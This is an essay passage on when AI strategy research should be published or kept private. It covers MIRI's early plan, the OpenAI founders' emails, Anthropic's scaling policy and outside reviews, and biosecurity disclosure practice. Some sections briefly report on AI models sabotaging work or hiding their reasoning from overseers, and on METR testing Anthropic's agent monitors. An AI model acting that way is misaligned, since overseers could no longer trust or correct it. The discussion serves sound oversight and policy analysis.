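MIRI's early strategy is much easier to examine than its secret research because people discussed it in public at the time. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai asks whether MIRI was right, around 2013, to plan to build a friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. He expects defenders to say that the plan was worth trying because nobody knew then how hard the problem was, and it might have turned out to be easy.

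Dai thought MIRI's plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. He worried that a small team might miss safety problems that were hard to recognise and believe it had succeeded. He recalled asking Yudkowsky how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Dai would have been more comfortable if thousands of leading researchers had examined the design over years or decades, as cryptographers do with new ciphers before the American standards agency approves one. He argued that the plan couldn't include such a review because it depended on speed and secrecy.

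Another participant replied that experts can sometimes know that a system is fairly secure, even though many amateurs wrongly believe their own systems are. That is true of ciphers, but one of the main reasons experts trust a cipher is that many other people have tried and failed to break it.

A defender of the plan in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* had understood MIRI's case to be that the plan was very bad but every alternative was worse. Under that argument, if MIRI had held back, another project would probably have faced the same hidden safety problems, with its own staff in a position to seize enormous power. To reject the plan, critics would therefore have to show that an alternative would have gone better, as well as finding faults in it.

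Participants disagreed about what the plan had been. One of them, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered different aims from those Dai described: to make technical progress, build a public field of research and help important decision-makers think more clearly. Others found old statements that supported Dai. In 2013, for instance, MIRI had adopted a mission statement under which it would itself build a smarter-than-human AI "as necessary". Both descriptions may be accurate for different years. Nobody could have checked this if MIRI had kept its early strategy in private documents.

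The history also shows that public criticism can achieve little. Dai says he was already arguing against the plan in 2004, and anyone at MIRI could have read his objections. By his account, MIRI gave up the plan mainly because of new evidence that the technical problem was hard. So even if MIRI had published its later research and an outsider had found the fatal flaw in 2018, MIRI's leaders might not have listened.

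### Habryka's claim about confidentiality

Oliver Habryka heads the organisation that runs LessWrong. In an online argument about when people should promise confidentiality, he said that limits on sharing information had, as far as he could tell, caused most of the major failures around him in recent years. He wanted people to understand that agreeing to keep a secret has serious drawbacks, and to expect others to refuse.

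Habryka is well placed to have an opinion, since he knows many of the people and organisations that work on AI safety. But he didn't list the failures in that exchange or explain how secrecy had caused each one. Nearly every organisation, including the successful ones, keeps some things confidential. If secrecy played a part in eight out of ten failures and eight out of ten successes, nobody could use it to predict which projects were likely to fail. Somebody would have to show, case by case, that a person who could have prevented the failure didn't know enough to act.

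A person who refuses to keep secrets can also end up less informed. One participant in the argument said they would now be slightly more careful about what they said in front of Habryka. An employee who has noticed a serious mistake may describe it only to someone who promises not to repeat it.

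## Strategy inside AI companies and the outsiders allowed to see it

AI companies have the same reasons as funders and researchers to keep strategy private, as well as commercial and legal ones. Outsiders can read some of OpenAI's early thinking because its founders' emails became public through a lawsuit. More recently, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let a few outsiders read unpublished documents and comment on them publicly.

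### Commercial and legal motives

Unlike a foundation, an AI company can lose customers if others learn its plans. Revealing how much computing power it expects to need, or which product it might delay, helps its competitors and may worry its investors. Its staff also know that a court can order it to hand over documents. A memo listing the ways a product could cause a disaster would be useful to a critic, but also to anyone who sued after a disaster, so company lawyers have reason to discourage people from writing it.

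*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives four main reasons for cutting passages from the company's published risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Only public safety is about information hazards in the usual sense, so Anthropic could have good legal or commercial reasons to withhold a passage that would endanger nobody.

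Commercial motives can also favour openness. For example, many researchers want to publish, so a company that lets them can hire better people. This was part of OpenAI's early strategy.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A critic could have agreed that AI couldn't be stopped and still asked whether a new laboratory would replace Google as the leader or just give it someone to race against. Critics of OpenAI raised that question in 2017, but they couldn't read its founders' reasoning until 2024.

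*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* also shows how the founders responded to an early objection. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an unnamed correspondent told Musk that releasing AI as open-source software wouldn't solve the safety problem and might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever replied within an hour. He summarised the worry that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware if AI suddenly became very powerful and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI.

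Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

An outsider had warned that OpenAI's strategy might have the opposite of its intended effect, and the founders had largely agreed in private. This was a success for private criticism, but other people with the same worry couldn't ask how OpenAI would know when it was getting close, or whether it would be too late by then to start keeping secrets.

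OpenAI partly disclosed its plan to share less research over time. In March 2016, its co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact checker, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI's 2018 charter also said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing. Brockman's draft mentioned only how openness benefited the world, and the public didn't learn until much later that the founders valued it partly because it helped them hire.

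By 2024 Musk was suing OpenAI, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded with a post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), which quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had agreed to less openness. The quotation in the main text stopped just before the words about recruitment. When a company chooses which extracts of its private reasoning to publish, readers may miss the least flattering part.

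OpenAI released more emails in December 2024 in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In one from July 2017, Sutskever argued that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" and go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, as soon as possible. He also thought that human-level AI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, and that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. Robotics was far from solved in 2020, and outside experts could have questioned that forecast in 2017.

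The remark about hardware is more relevant to possible sign errors. Sutskever wrote it less than four months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, when critics were already arguing that the company would intensify competition with DeepMind. The email would have given them good evidence, but it wouldn't have shown that the grant did harm, since OpenAI might have sought the same advantage anyway.

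The emails also provide some evidence of how much influence came with the grant. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reporting Altman's remark that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit". This account is second-hand, and Karnofsky may not have opposed the decision even if it irked him. But he was on the board, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 anyway.

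Even OpenAI's founders didn't always tell one another what they thought. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over the new company, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that he and Brockman had several important concerns they hadn't raised. In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he explained that they had feared damaging the relationship, losing the other men's respect or driving them away. OpenAI says it rejected Musk's terms that month because they would have given him unilateral control. The founders had full access to the plans, but they had nearly made a final commitment before two of them mentioned their doubts.

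The case went to trial in 2026, and Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes how the exhibits came out piece by piece. The messages listed by Tech Emails include a text in which Musk called OpenAI a "bait and switch" after seeing its $20 billion valuation, and a discussion of ChatGPT between Altman and Microsoft's chief executive. These messages are more about money and control than about whether OpenAI's strategy was good for the world.

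Lawyers in a lawsuit look for documents that bear on a legal claim, and each side publicises the ones that help it. A long internal debate about AI races might never come out if neither side needed it. The emails released in the lawsuit are therefore good evidence of some things the founders believed, but weak evidence of what they failed to consider.

### The challenge to publish plans

In August 2022, OpenAI voluntarily published a plan describing how it hoped to use AI systems to help align more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI disagreed with the approach but strongly welcomed the plan's publication. That December, their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up the pair's challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans.

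They argued that writing a plan makes a company put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice when two of them conflict, or when new evidence undermines one and the rest of the plan has to change. They also hoped companies would compete to have the most sensible plan. A company could leave some steps vague so that it didn't reveal how to build more powerful AI, or put readers off a good but strange idea that was hard to explain briefly.

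Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one. A commenter thought it more likely that both companies had done a lot of strategic thinking but hadn't agreed on a view or written it down clearly. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true. Critics can ask a company to release existing documents, but those won't reveal a shared strategy if its staff never agreed on one.

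Another commenter thought MIRI should have shown the companies a draft first. Someone who had interviewed many forum writers disagreed, saying that this expectation doubled or tripled the effort of writing about organisations and had several times stopped people from saying important things. Bensinger wanted sharing a draft to be optional. A critic of MIRI replied that its staff could be careless because people took them seriously whatever they wrote, and that flawed criticism from such a prominent group could discourage less prominent people who disagreed.

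Yudkowsky and Soares, who were thinking of publishing their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan, also used the post to challenge readers to write theirs first. This would show whether anyone else could find the same flaws, and keep the first critics from deferring to MIRI.

Anthropic and DeepMind both published strategy documents about three months after MIRI's challenge. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) described what the company would do if making AI safe turned out to be easy, hard or nearly impossible. It also explained why Anthropic thought safety research required building advanced models, so critics could dispute the company's reason for existing. In the same month, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah outlined the strategy of DeepMind's alignment team, rather than a plan for the whole company. MIRI's challenge may have had some effect, but both companies may already have been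 preparing these documents.

### METR's review of a risk report

A published plan usually leaves out the evidence behind it. Anthropic has tried to address this by showing some of the missing material to METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, co-wrote the report.

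METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Over about ten weeks, METR read the report without redactions, a draft of an internal review, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence for one of Anthropic's past safety decisions. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's.

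METR's main objection was that Anthropic was too confident it would notice if a model had harmful motives. It also thought the report didn't explain how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. These objections slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, but it still agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic initially told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

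METR also checked what Anthropic had removed from the public version. It found the cuts small, clearly marked and reasonable, and could tell readers which ones affected its own judgment. This helps readers who can't see the missing passages, though they have to trust METR. METR in turn had to trust Anthropic on some points it couldn't verify directly, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had used to train newer models.

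Anthropic chose METR and, under a nondisclosure agreement, could examine the review before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information rather than a chance to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. METR could therefore publish its disagreements, but under this agreement outsiders couldn't have seen the review if the two organisations had failed to settle what was confidential.

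METR's review covered the risk from particular models. METR wasn't asked whether Anthropic should be developing advanced AI, or whether doing so sped up its rivals. The review could correct an estimate of sabotage risk from, say, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without correcting any mistaken belief that the company was slowing the race.

METR also worked close enough to Anthropic's field to share some of its assumptions. In the earlier model of detection, ten insiders with a 60% chance of a shared blind spot find a mistake 38% of the time. Adding a reviewer with a 50% chance of noticing the mistake raises this to 69% if the reviewer never shares the blind spot, but only to 54% if the reviewer shares it half the time.

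METR has since reviewed two more Anthropic reports. For the first review, published in March 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). The second, in May, covered only a report's section on AI systems automating research (METR, 2026). METR published original and updated versions of both reviews because Anthropic was revising the reports, so readers can see how the criticism changed.

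### Outside review under Anthropic's policy

Since 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, Anthropic has had to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies would create similar risks anyway, it must also compare itself with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. The reports therefore contain strategy as well as risk estimates.

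Anthropic argues in the policy that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. A pause by a leading company could instead make the world safer if it persuaded governments to act or encouraged rivals to slow down. Anyone can raise this objection because Anthropic published its argument, although the evidence about competitors may be confidential.

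Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research, and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is capable enough. Its chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is heavily redacted. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board.

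Under version 3.0, Anthropic selected reviewers after consulting the board and the Trust. In April 2026, Anthropic let the Trust approve the choice and request a review. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people conducting the review can't have close personal relationships with its staff. They also shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to pick a friendly reviewer, but the company still draws up the list of candidates.

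Reviewers may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They may also dispute any of the report's key claims, which could include the claim that the benefits justify the risks. However, the policy calls for expertise in testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, and someone with that expertise may know little about how governments or rival companies would respond to a pause.

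Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lets the company divide a report among reviewers with different expertise. This should improve the review of each section, but it could mean that no outsider examines the whole argument. One reviewer might check the risk of sabotage and another the risk of biological weapons, while neither asks whether the company's growth is speeding up the AI race. The new version also requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction and try to give a brief reason for it.

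An outside review that criticizes a report may arrive after Anthropic's board and the Trust have considered it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve a report before sending it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to finish outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, but doesn't yet require this. Reviewers have no veto, so their influence depends on whether the company, its employees or the public take them seriously.

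In its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research institute GovAI welcomes the extra transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

An outsider who works inside a company can see more than the documents its staff choose to send. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) says that one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. An Anthropic employee initiated the project. METR published weaknesses the researcher found, but the assignment concerned one safety system, not the company's strategy.

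METR has also tried to get more freedom to publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies shared information about the risks of using AI internally, but none had the right to approve the industry-wide report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements but warned that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies as one of three steps towards controlling the pace of AI development. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. As of early October, the commitments were less than a month old, too recent to judge by their results.

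The value of outside evaluators will depend largely on the terms they work under. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss at will, or who needs its permission to publish, will find it harder to report a serious disagreement. Evaluators also need access to discussions of strategy. Someone who can test every model but never sees a memo about competitors cannot notice that the company has misjudged a race with them.

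Having evaluators present before a decision is made would solve the problem of late reviews. But an evaluator who spends years with the same colleagues may come to share their assumptions. Companies could reduce this risk by replacing evaluators regularly and choosing some who disagree with the company's basic strategy.

### What employees may say

Employees already have much of the access that outside evaluators want, but they have usually promised to keep what they learn confidential. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they didn't sign. Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, left in spring 2024 and refused to sign.

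After journalists reported these terms in May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from them and promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares. US senators then asked whether it would also give up other ways of punishing critics, such as barring them from the events where employees can sell their shares. Shares in a private company are worth much less to someone who can't sell them. OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled vested shares, which didn't address the question.

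In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses and said the company was removing them. Anthropic's policy now forbids non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone who signs an agreement with a non-disparagement clause may disclose that the clause exists.

These changes make it easier to criticise a company but not to show the evidence. A former employee can say that a plan is dangerous but usually can't publish the memo that describes it. Readers then have to decide how far to trust the critic, as they do when someone defends a conclusion by citing a document they can't see.

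Anthropic's employees can also report possible breaches of its policy internally and anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Version 3.0 of the policy promised the unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. The reduction probably matters less than whether the employees who get the unredacted reports include anyone who doubts the company's strategy.

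Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees who work on the most serious AI risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Both the law and Anthropic's reporting system are better suited to reporting a broken rule or an identifiable danger than a mistaken strategy. An employee who believes that a lawful product launch will speed up a race may have no violation to report, even if the launch does more harm than a breach of the policy would.

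## Weighing the hazard of publication against a missed error

A simple rule can compare the harm that publishing an analysis might do with the harm from a mistake that outside readers would have caught. The rule is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

### A decision rule

Suppose a foundation's staff have written a private analysis that recommends helping the most careful AI company stay ahead of its rivals. To decide whether to publish it, they need five estimates:

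- q, the chance that the strategy has the wrong sign (in the earlier model of detection, q stood for something else)
- D, the extra chance that publication reveals the mistake if there is one
- a, the chance that the foundation acts on the finding
- V, the harm that it then avoids
- H, the expected harm of publishing

The staff should publish when

q × D × a × V > H.

Suppose q is 0.2 and a is 0.5. In the model of detection, adding twenty fairly able outsiders to ten insiders raised the chance of finding a mistake by 40 percentage points, while adding twenty who rarely noticed anything raised it by 6 points. If D is 0.40, as with the able outsiders, the left side is 0.2 × 0.40 × 0.5 × V, so the foundation can accept a hazard of up to 4% of V. If D is 0.06, as with the other group, the limit falls to 0.6% of V.

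Two people can therefore agree about everything except D and still reach opposite decisions. If the strategy would do 100 units of harm and publishing has an expected harm of 2 units, someone who thinks D is 0.40 should publish and someone who thinks it is 0.06 should not.

D could also vary more than this. With the same able outsiders, it is only about 0.04 if the insiders never share a blind spot, but almost 0.6 if they share one 90% of the time. Staff can at least try to estimate H by imagining how a reader might misuse a particular passage. To estimate D, they have to guess how often strangers would notice something they have missed, and the groups that most need outside readers may be the most confident that they can manage without them.

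The value of 0.5 for a is probably too high, since critics of the OpenAI grant and of training from human feedback didn't get either decision reversed. If a is only 0.1, publishing is worth a hazard of at most 0.8% of V, even when the outsiders are able.

V depends on what the foundation does once it knows about the mistake. If it abandons a strategy that would have done 100 units of harm and leaves the money in the bank, V is 100. If it instead spends the money on a policy that does 60 units of good, V is 160. With D at 0.40, this raises the acceptable hazard from 4 units to 6.4. V is smaller if another funder takes over the abandoned plan.

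### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores false alarms, in which public critics talk the foundation out of a strategy that is right. The strategy has an 80% chance of being right. If a right strategy would do 50 units of good and critics would stop it 5% of the time, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 50 = 2 units, half of the 4-unit benefit of publishing when V is 100 and D is 0.40. The rule also ignores two benefits of publishing, since readers would correct size errors and other funders could use the analysis.

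It also leaves out timing. Since publication can't be undone, waiting makes sense if the staff expect to learn more about the hazard. But if the foundation spends its money evenly over two years, a mistake found after one year has already done half its damage. Staff who wait without a plan for learning more lose part of V for no benefit.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They think researchers should disregard the argument, which authors sometimes make, that publishing does little harm because somebody else will soon publish the same idea. If ten researchers each publish because the other nine probably will, an idea gets out that all ten might have preferred to withhold. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in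 which the idea gets out because one researcher is too optimistic.

Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside the argument that a publication adds little to the existing literature. That seems too strict when the idea is already widely known, since one more author's silence would protect nobody and deprive that author of some criticism.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider the chance that dangerous readers would discover the idea independently. Publication is most useful to readers who could use an idea but wouldn't have thought of it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". For example, a great power's intelligence service has probably already considered whether a small lead in AI could be decisive, and a lone extremist can't do much with the idea. A government with plenty of money but few AI strategists might learn something from it.

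Perhaps the most serious omission is that staff judge the hazard in private. If they decide that an analysis is too dangerous to publish, no outsider can tell them if its dangerous idea was already published ten years ago. They may also overestimate H because keeping the analysis secret spares them embarrassment.

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, noticed a similar incentive in computer security. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he argues that organisations that don't face a market test, notably government agencies, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is best for society. His argument may also apply to foundations, which don't face a market test either.

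### Swire's model of when disclosure helps security

Swire wanted to reconcile two slogans. Many programmers believe there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can examine a system will find its flaws and help to fix them. Military officers are more likely to believe that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. This gives four cases, shown here with examples from AI strategy:

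| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: a summary of familiar arguments about AI races | Open source: an essay on whether grants to AI companies speed up a race |
| Much help to attackers | Military: a list of legislators whom a campaign hopes to win over | Information sharing: an analysis of loopholes in a draft AI law |

The loophole analysis would help companies that want to evade the law as well as the legislators who could fix it. Its author could show it to the legislators first and publish it once they have closed the loopholes.

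Secrecy works best against an attacker who gets only one try. Swire's example is a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may well fall in the first time, but if he survives and tells his friends, they will all walk around it. Hackers can probe a computer system thousands of times with little effort and share what they learn, so hidden defenses soon stop working.

A negotiating position resembles the first attack, because the negotiators may need to hide it only until they reach a deal. A foundation that makes grants every year based on the same theory is more like the computer system. Its opponents can work out much of the theory from the grants, so the foundation gains less by hiding it the longer it is in use. Friendly critics still can't read the argument behind it.

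Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when no hierarchy can make them all fix the problem. These conditions fit general AI strategy research fairly well, because many funders, companies and government offices act on it and nobody can order them all to correct a shared mistake. They fit one company's negotiating plan badly, since the company knows who needs to see the plan and can tell them what to change.

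The open-source view also assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, which isn't always true even of software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed software flaws with those disclosed in a more limited way, and reports that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets.

In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), the security writer Adam Shostack objected that Swire hadn't fully appreciated how hard it is to estimate what attackers learn from each attack. Defenders who underestimate this will keep relying on a secret that attackers already know. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make.

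Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying lessons from software to AI research. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but many misuses of AI exploit social habits. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

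Shevlane and Dafoe's argument carries over to strategy only in part. A foundation that is willing to cancel a harmful grant can do so quite easily. But if a published analysis convinces a general that a small lead in AI would let him disarm a rival, there is no equivalent of a software patch to fix that. Shevlane and Dafoe also deal mainly with deliberate misuse and leave out wider effects such as military instability, so their framework doesn't cover the races that worry many AI strategists.

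### Helping good actors more than bad ones

Gregory Lewis, who doubted that secrecy makes organisations steadily worse, has proposed that authors disclose information in whatever way helps good actors most compared with bad ones. That often means telling everyone, for instance when there are no bad actors, when bad actors already know the information or can't use it, or when the author can't reach only the good ones. In other cases it means choosing whom to tell.

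Lewis looks for ways to lower H in the decision rule while keeping D high. He thinks security services come closer to the right balance than academics do. He argues that if the FBI is much better than terrorists at finding exploitable weaknesses, it would be unwise to describe those weaknesses on a blog. But he admits that selective disclosure can backfire, because security researchers who hold back their discoveries may fall behind hackers who trade tips freely.

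In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) apply this idea to biology. They advise scientists to consider hazards before starting the work, and to ask how much the results would help good and bad actors. Trying to suppress a finished paper can draw attention to it.

A private judgment of hazard can be wrong, and the resulting secrecy can make the error harder to find. In 2013, researchers thought they had identified a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. Because it was believed that no antitoxin was available, a journal let them publish their findings without the genetic sequence. This limited the number of laboratories that could develop an antitoxin or check the claim. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and showed that an existing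 antitoxin worked.

Lewis and colleagues want a stronger case for disclosure when the worst outcome is graver. For botulinum toxin, the worst outcome might have been a new terrorist weapon. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Supporters of publication argued that it warned other scientists and encouraged work on drugs against smallpox, while opponents thought it only made the world more dangerous.

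Publishing and withholding research can both be risky. In 2011, a Dutch laboratory reported making H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Publishing the mutations could help someone make a dangerous virus, but withholding them could make it harder to notice the same mutations arising in nature. An American advisory board at first recommended against publishing this work and a related study. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, reviewers ultimately decided in favour of publication in this and several other disputed cases, including the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

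### More recent practice in biosecurity

Biosecurity researchers have since proposed more formal procedures. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a biosecurity centre at RAND, an American research institute. Researchers assess a project when they propose it, in its early stages and before publication. They score the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 5. Depending on the scores, the centre may publish everything, publish without the methods or sensitive data, share the results only with people who need them, or stop the research.

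Atanda and colleagues admit that such scores can hide large differences in probability between unlikely events. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance may fall into the same category, although a disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm has an expected harm of 1 unit at 0.01% and 100 units at 1%. Their procedure also doesn't fully solve the problem of private judgment, because every decision stays inside the centre, even though its leaders can ask an independent group of experts for advice.

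A Microsoft project went further in letting outsiders decide who could see sensitive material. Its researchers had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA manufacturers' screening systems failed to recognise them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers worked confidentially with those companies and others for ten months to improve the screening, and delayed publication until many companies had adopted the improvements. Some of the experts they consulted wanted full transparency so that people could repeat the work, while others urged restraint.

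When the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, the researchers left the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Scientists can ask IBBIS for access by explaining who they are and what they want to do, and a committee of experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and IBBIS can release it more widely if the danger passes. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose similar tiers for the tools themselves.

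A strategy group could copy parts of this arrangement, but a committee that admits only recognised experts might turn away the unconventional critic who would notice a shared blind spot. Strategy is also harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Biologists can often remove a sequence or a method and still report their main finding, but in a strategy analysis the argument itself may be dangerous.

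### One analysis, five forms of disclosure

The foundation's analysis is easier than most to divide into parts to publish and parts to withhold. It contains the careful company's confidential estimate of its lead over its rivals and the names of officials who might support it. It also assumes that the rivals won't speed up in response to the foundation's help, and a critic could question that assumption without knowing the names or the size of the lead. With q at 0.2, a at 0.5 and V at 100, the expected benefit of any disclosure is 10 × D.

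Full publication lets everyone examine the reasoning, but it also lets rivals see how far behind they are. Suppose H is therefore 5. Even with able outsiders, the benefit is only 4, so the foundation shouldn't publish the whole analysis. If the foundation would reverse course on learning of a mistake, however, V would be 160 and the benefit 6.4, so it should publish.

The staff could publish the assumptions and the main argument without the sensitive details. Some mistakes would be harder to find, so suppose D falls to 0.30, or to 0.05 if outsiders rarely notice anything. H falls only to 1, because rivals would still learn that the foundation plans to help the company. Partial publication works only if the staff state the assumption about rivals explicitly.

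The foundation could instead release the full analysis after a year. By then the estimate of the lead would be out of date and some of the officials would have moved on, so let H be 1.5. But half the damage from a missed error would already be done, which reduces V to 50. Delay is more useful when somebody can reduce the hazard in the meantime, as the DNA companies did. The foundation should also set the release date in advance, or it may keep finding reasons to wait.

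Another option is to let two critics who disagree with the strategy read everything. If each has a 25% chance of noticing the mistake and doesn't share the insiders' blind spot, D is about 0.27. H might be 0.2 because of the risk of a leak.

Finally, the foundation could ask an outside judge whether the analysis is hazardous. METR did something similar when it checked what Anthropic had removed from its sabotage report. Suppose the staff estimate H at 5 because their fears are equally likely to be exaggerated, which would make H 1, or justified, which would make it 9. If the judge can tell which and the foundation publishes only in the safer case, D averages 0.20. H averages 0.5, plus 0.1 for the risk that the judge leaks the analysis. The judge doesn't have to be an expert on AI races to do this, but a judge who isn't one may not notice that the strategy is wrong.

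The table gives the expected benefit minus H for each option:

| Option | D with able outsiders | H | Net benefit with able outsiders | Net benefit if outsiders rarely notice mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 0.40 | 5 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Assumptions without sensitive details | 0.30 | 1 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Full release after a year | 0.40 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| Two invited critics | 0.27 | 0.2 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
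| Outside judge of hazards | 0.20 | 0.6 | +1.4 | −0.1 |

The invited critics do equally well in both columns because their chance of noticing the mistake doesn't depend on the ability of strangers. In the last column, the judge can't help because publishing isn't worthwhile even when H is only 1.

The result for invited critics depends heavily on whom the foundation invites. If the two critics always share the insiders' blind spot, they raise the chance of detection by only about one percentage point, which is worth 0.1, less than the risk of a leak. Staff may well choose such critics in good faith, since the critics they find most reasonable are likely to share their assumptions. They could ask a known opponent of the strategy to choose the critics, or publish the assumptions and see who objects.

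The foundation can also combine the options by showing the analysis to the two independent critics and then asking the judge whether to publish. The critics will already have found some of the mistakes that able outsiders would find, so publication adds only about 0.22 to the chance of detection. That gain still outweighs a hazard of 1, and the two steps together have a net benefit of about 3.0, more than any single option in the table.
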